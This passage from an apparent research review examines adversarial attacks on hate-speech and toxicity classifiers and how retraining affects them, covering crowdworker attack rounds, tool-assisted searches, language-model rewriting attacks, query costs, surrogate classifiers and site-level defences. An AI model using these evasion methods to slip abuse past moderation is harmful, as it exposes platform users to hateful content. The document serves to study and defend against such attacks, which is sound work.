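People can use words such as "disgusting" against any group. A model that learns from posts about one group that "disgsuting" means "disgusting" can therefore recognize the same misspelling in posts about another group.

Hate speech draws on different stereotypes for different targets. Yoder and colleagues found that "bathroom" was among the words most typical of hate against LGBTQ+ people, "bomb" of hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "gas" of hate against Jews. All three words are harmless in most other posts. A model that has learned the false association between Muslims and bombs has not learned what "gas" means in an antisemitic post, and training on misspelled words will not teach it that meaning.

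This explanation fits the results on held-out groups, but Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged over all of HateCheck's tests for each group, so they did not measure misspellings separately. The explanation also applies only to words that people use against many groups. A disguised slur usually refers to one group, and a model that has never seen the slur may not recognise it even after correcting the spelling.

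In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle when a familiar insult appears in an unfamiliar combination, even if the training data mark which words name the target and which express the abuse. They generated about 364,000 posts in which each expression occurs equally often in every context. Training on these and on real posts improved results on about 8,000 manually checked posts with new combinations. Such training can stop a model from associating a general insult with one target, but it does not teach it stereotypes missing from the data.

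Zhang and colleagues found that training on all 34 groups gave better results on poorly detected groups than training on each of those groups alone.

### Searching for new types of harm

Developers could try to fill gaps in their training data with a program that finds attacks of a type they have not collected. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested this on Civil Comments, a set of forum comments labeled for five types of harm. For each type, they gave attack programs 25 toxic comments of other types and measured how often the output both fooled Perspective and belonged to the missing type.

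The first method replaced words with synonyms. The second, Polyjuice, used the small language model GPT-2 to rewrite comments. The third, Discover-Adapt, prompted the much larger PaLM 2 to name a type of toxicity and then rewrite the comment to fit it. The table shows how often each method's comments fooled Perspective and, in brackets, how often they both fooled it and belonged to the missing type.

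| Missing type | Synonyms | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6% (0%) | 44% (2.8%) | 22% (5.0%) |
| Sexually explicit | 20% (0%) | 46% (0%) | 32% (3.5%) |
| Insult | 16% (0%) | 35% (0%) | 26% (3.6%) |
| Obscene | 18% (2.0%) | 48% (0.8%) | 32% (1.2%) |
| Threat | 12% (0%) | 49% (5.4%) | 22% (2.6%) |

Synonyms fooled Perspective far less often here than in the *HateBench* attacks, probably because this program picked words at random instead of searching for those that lower the score. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how well Perspective would resist an attack that does search.

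The best prompting method found a successful attack of a missing type only 5% of the time. The figures are rough because each comes from samples of 50 texts, in which 5% is two or three texts. PaLM 2 also classified the texts by type, and its labels matched human labels on only 76% to 86% of a balanced sample. Some rewrites may no longer have been toxic. In one case, Discover-Adapt replaced a profanity with "insane".

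The experiment shows that programs starting from known abuse mostly produce more abuse of the same types. At a success rate of 5%, a developer would have to generate 20,000 texts to obtain 1,000 useful ones, and then find them. The experiment does not measure how well a classifier resists unfamiliar harms, because the missing types were new to the attack programs but not necessarily to Perspective.

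Choosing a generator by its attack success rate could make the problem worse. When identity attacks were missing from the training data, a method that had PaLM 2 explain why a comment was toxic before rewriting it fooled Perspective 57% of the time, more often than any other method, but none of its successes were identity attacks. Training on its output would give the classifier many difficult examples of harms already in the data without filling the gap in identity attacks.

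Language models are better at generating missing kinds of toxic examples when someone names those kinds first. The ToxiGen and PersonaHate teams covered many groups because they listed them in advance. In Lal and colleagues' experiment, 26% of Discover-Adapt's texts contained identity attacks when it used types of toxicity from a general list that PaLM 2 had written, but only 13% did when PaLM 2 looked for types already present in the comment. Developers can therefore use language models to expand a list of known harms, but someone still has to notice a new stereotype or newly targeted group before adding it.

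## What happens when retrained classifiers are attacked again

Attacks on retrained classifiers succeeded less often or took longer in most of the tests below, but no retrained classifier stopped them completely. In the clearest record for toxic language, from 2019, crowdworkers got 74% of their messages past the original classifier and 19% past its second retrained version. They succeeded much more often once they could write replies within a conversation, which the classifier's training had not covered.

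### A static test and a re-attack on the same classifier

Suppose a developer takes 100 toxic posts that a classifier catches and runs an attack that alters each one until the classifier misses it. The developer stores the 100 altered posts, trains a new classifier on similar examples and tests it on the stored ones. It misses 15, so the attack success rate on this static test is 15%. The developer then runs the attack again, this time against the new classifier, starting from the same 100 original posts, and 60 get through. These numbers are invented, but gaps of this size occur in real tests.

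Nobody chose the stored versions to fool the new classifier, so the 15 that do succeed by chance. The 15% success rate applies to an attacker who prepared posts before the retraining and submits each one once. A persistent attacker would keep altering the 85 posts that failed.

Repetition alone can close much of the gap. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries gets through is

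1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.15, six tries give 62%, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, includes a checklist for avoiding common mistakes. According to the checklist, researchers should say what the attacker knows, adapt their attacks to the defence, include attacks absent from training, check that a longer search would not succeed more often, and report clean accuracy. The guide calls these items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy all of them. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a defence, goes through the checklist item by item.

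*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them. For each, the researchers read the paper and the code, worked out why the defence might fail and built an attack around that weakness. They conclude that a claim of resistance needs to be tested against a strong attack of this kind, not that the underlying ideas are worthless. Bespalov and colleagues met part of this standard when they reran ToxicTrap on their retrained classifiers. The search adapted to each new classifier, but the permitted edits stayed the same.

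### Three rounds of attacks by crowdworkers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained BERT on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would accept. The workers saw only whether the model classified a message as OK or not OK. They could earn up to five points per session and had two tries at each point.

After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the model on them, along with Wikipedia comments and friendly chat, and started the next round. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the newest model and the original.

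| Round | Newest model | Messages that got past it | Messages that got past the original | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 74% | 74% | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 32% | 76% | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 19% | 83% | 1.60 |

The original model still missed at least three quarters of the messages, so the workers had not become worse at writing them. Their success against the newest model must have fallen mainly because of the retraining. In Vidgen and colleagues' later project, by contrast, hateful posts fooled the model about as often in the fourth round as in the second. Those annotators worked from lists of tricks and from real hateful posts, while Dinan and colleagues gave their workers at most a topic, such as bowling or podcasts. The extra preparation may have helped Vidgen and colleagues' annotators keep up with the retraining.

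The workers also changed what they wrote. When Dinan and colleagues asked for offensive messages with no model to fool, 18% of the messages contained profanity. That share fell to 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The share containing the word "not" rose from 6% to 10% over the same rounds. Other messages relied on figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

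Training on earlier attacks helped more against later ones than training on ordinary data did. On stored messages from the third round, the model retrained once had an F1 of 32, compared with 14 for a model trained on three times as many ordinary offensive messages. Neither had trained on messages from that round. The model retrained once classified some of these messages correctly, but all of them had fooled the model retrained twice, so the second retraining had also introduced some new mistakes.

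The retrained models resisted attacks partly because they flagged more comments. Over three rounds of retraining, the share of offensive Wikipedia comments that the model caught rose from 82% to 86%, but the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. The last model therefore flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as the original.

Workers attacked that last model only within conversations, not with single messages. Dinan and colleagues showed them part of a friendly conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is harmless alone but insulting as a reply to someone who says they love to read. The average score rose from 1.60 to 2.89, even though the model had trained on one more round of attacks.

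The paper also reports that 77% of the messages in this setting got past both models. That doesn't match the score, because a 77% success rate with two tries per point would give an average of about 4.7. The same calculation comes close to the published scores for the first three rounds. If the 77% is right, the workers were again succeeding as often as they had at first.

Retraining on these replies worked better when the model could also read the conversation, with an F1 of 66 compared with 59 without it. A classifier that reads each message on its own lacks information that someone reading the conversation has, and training on more examples of the same kind can't supply it.

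### How long people needed to find a failure

A success rate doesn't show how long the attacker worked. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this on a related task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their classifier reads a short passage of fiction and a next sentence proposed by a language model, and rejects the sentence if it describes a character being injured.

Contractors, who could see the classifier's score throughout, first looked for failures by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased those failures. Next, the contractors got a tool that highlighted the most influential words and ranked replacements by how far each would lower the score. The researchers retrained the classifier on the results of each stage. The table gives the average number of minutes a contractor needed per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

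| Contractors | Original classifier | Retrained on all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to defeat the classifier, both with and without the software tool. But with the tool, they needed only six minutes more to defeat the retrained classifier than they had needed to defeat the original without it. An attacker who gets better software can therefore undo most of the gain from retraining.

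At the thresholds the researchers chose, both classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations and missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones, so this gain did not come from rejecting more harmless text. The retrained classifier also caught most of the stored attacks on earlier versions. New attacks on it worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in them.

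The injuries that got past the retrained classifier seemed milder, often implied instead of described. This is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier, made without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. When members of the research team used the tool, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The time it takes to find a failure therefore depends on who is searching.

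### Twenty rounds of retraining

Toxicity projects have stopped after a few rounds, so they can't show whether the gains would have continued. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty rounds of attacks and retraining on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. In each round, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences about ten fixed passages and saw the model's answer to each. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers retrained RoBERTa on all the data collected so far.

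The share of sentences that fooled the model fell over the rounds. A separate group of workers attacked a model that never changed, and their success rate stayed roughly constant, so the fall came from the retraining. The researchers stopped after twenty rounds because accuracy on held-out sentences had begun to level off. By then the best model answered 84.4% of an expert-written test correctly, compared with 93.2% for people, even after training on about 700 sentences per passage.

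For the first four rounds, models trained on sentences that people wrote without trying to fool a model did better on the expert test. By the end, models trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on the ordinary sentences. The adversarial data also cost about twice as much per example, because workers took longer to write and check it. If the same pattern holds for toxicity data, a developer who can pay for only three or four rounds may do better with ordinary posts, at least for catching undisguised abuse.

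The advantage did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two other inference data sets, the model trained on adversarial sentences was about as accurate as the one trained on ordinary sentences, and neither did noticeably better than the starting model. The gains from twenty rounds were therefore narrow, and similar gains may not help a platform that receives posts on every subject.

### Attackers that use language models to rewrite posts

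*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of a persistent automatic attacker. The researchers collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past moderation on real platforms until users reported them, and sorted them into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. The posts include abuse, pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrites the posts in a group using a shared strategy. After the classifier under attack labels the rewrites, the language model uses the failures to revise the strategy. The program keeps the revision only if it improves the group's score, and repeats this cycle for twelve rounds. The score depends on whether each rewrite gets past the classifier and how recognisable its harmful meaning remains, so the attack does not need the classifier's numerical score. A rewrite counts as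 a success only if it gets past the classifier and the language model rates its harmful meaning above a cut-off for recognisability. In a sample that people checked, about 84% of the rewrites above this cut-off kept their harmful meaning.

Jian and colleagues attacked three small open models before and after further training on moderation data from real platforms.

| Model | All categories, before | All categories, after | Abuse, before | Abuse, after |
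|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 97.0% |

The training made almost no difference. But it used stored platform data and no output from this attack, so we can learn little from the experiment about adversarial training on the attack itself. The experiment does show that developers can't rely on ordinary retraining to stop an attacker who keeps revising. The attack's success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so even a few revisions were dangerous.

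Seven larger models, which were not trained further for this test, resisted the attack better. It succeeded on an average of 62.5% of abusive posts across the seven models, and on 46.8% with GPT-5.5. Some of this resistance may come from a tendency to flag posts in general. The benchmark includes no harmless posts, so it can't measure how often the models flag those by mistake.

Other recent work also leaves this question open. Kang and colleagues, who trained a classifier on machine-written insults in Chinese, leave repeated rounds of attack and retraining to future work. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* re-attacked an updated OpenAI service and found it slightly more resistant, but the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training was the reason. *CHASE* (2026), which studied how to protect language models from harmful requests, found that over three cycles of attack and retraining,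 attackers succeeded more often but with less convincing results.

### The cost of each success

These tests gave attackers different information and measured their effort in different units.

| Test | Attacker | Feedback | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Crowdworkers | OK or not OK | Up to two tries per point |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Contractors with a tool | Score | 13 minutes per failure before retraining, 26 after |
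| Bespalov and colleagues, tweets | Program | Score | 48 queries per tweet before retraining, 78 after |
| Jian and colleagues | Language model | Whether each rewrite passed | Twelve rounds per group of posts |

The average number of queries per attempt understates the effect of retraining, because the attacker also wastes queries on posts that never get through. A better measure is

queries per success = queries per attempt ÷ success rate

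For ToxicTrap on tweets, this gives about 66 queries per success before retraining. After training on five other attacks, it gives between 900 and 1,300, assuming that the published averages include failed attempts. On the Jigsaw comments, the attack still succeeded 60% and 72% of the time after retraining, but each success took about three times as many queries as before, an increase that success rates alone don't show.

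An attacker can avoid these repeated queries by preparing posts on a local imitation of the classifier, which requires querying the target only to score the imitation's training posts. *HateBench* trained each imitation on about 5,800 scored posts, which is roughly the number of queries that TextFooler makes to attack 18 posts against Perspective. A smaller training set takes fewer queries but produces a worse imitation. With 100 scored posts instead of the full set, the attack's success rate against TweetHate fell from 50% to 23%.

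Retraining can also force attackers to weaken their message. After retraining, ToxicTrap had to change more of the words in each tweet, and Dinan and colleagues' workers had to avoid profanity almost entirely. If people can publish an insult only after making it vague or hard to read, moderation has had some benefit that the attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Whether higher costs protect a site

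These results suggest that retraining does not enable a classifier to stop a determined person, but it may still reduce the amount of abuse on a site, since most people will not spend 44 minutes on one insult. Whether that is enough for a particular site depends largely on how many tries the site allows. The table applies the formula for repeated tries to Dinan and colleagues' first and third rounds.

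| Tries | At least one message past the original | At least one message past the model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 2 | 93% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 88% |

The figures for five and ten tries are calculated, not measured. Real people learn from each rejection, which would raise the figures. But someone who wants to publish one particular message may succeed less often, because they have fewer alternatives than the workers, who could write any insult they liked.

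A site would keep most of the benefit of retraining if it suspended accounts after two blocked messages, but would lose most of it if it allowed ten tries. Suspensions work only if new accounts are hard to get. Rate limits help much less, because TextFooler needs only minutes per post even at one query per second. *HateBench* suggests watching for long series of nearly identical queries, which its word-by-word attacks produce.

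Hiding the scores mainly hinders programs. Those attacks use most of their queries to find the words that affect the score. Removing one word from an abusive post may lower the score without changing the label, so a program that sees only labels often can't tell which word mattered. But Dinan and colleagues' workers succeeded without scores, and Jian and colleagues' attack doesn't depend on them. Hiding scores also does little if a site uses an open classifier such as Detoxify, which anyone can download and query in private.

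The speed of retraining determines how long an evasion remains useful. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, retraining added 13 minutes to the search for a failure with the tool. That is about eight extra seconds per post if the resulting wording works for 100 posts before the developer reacts, or six and a half minutes per post if it works for only two. Slow retraining is especially harmful to a site facing Jian and colleagues' attack, because one strategy works on a whole group of similar posts.

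Wallace and colleagues completed each round of writing, checking and retraining in about 24 hours, so a daily cycle is possible for a small task. A platform must first discover the evasion, which often happens only when users report the posts. Jigsaw's Perspective service, working on a slower schedule, eventually caught several of the misspellings published in 2017, but by then researchers had found other edits that worked.
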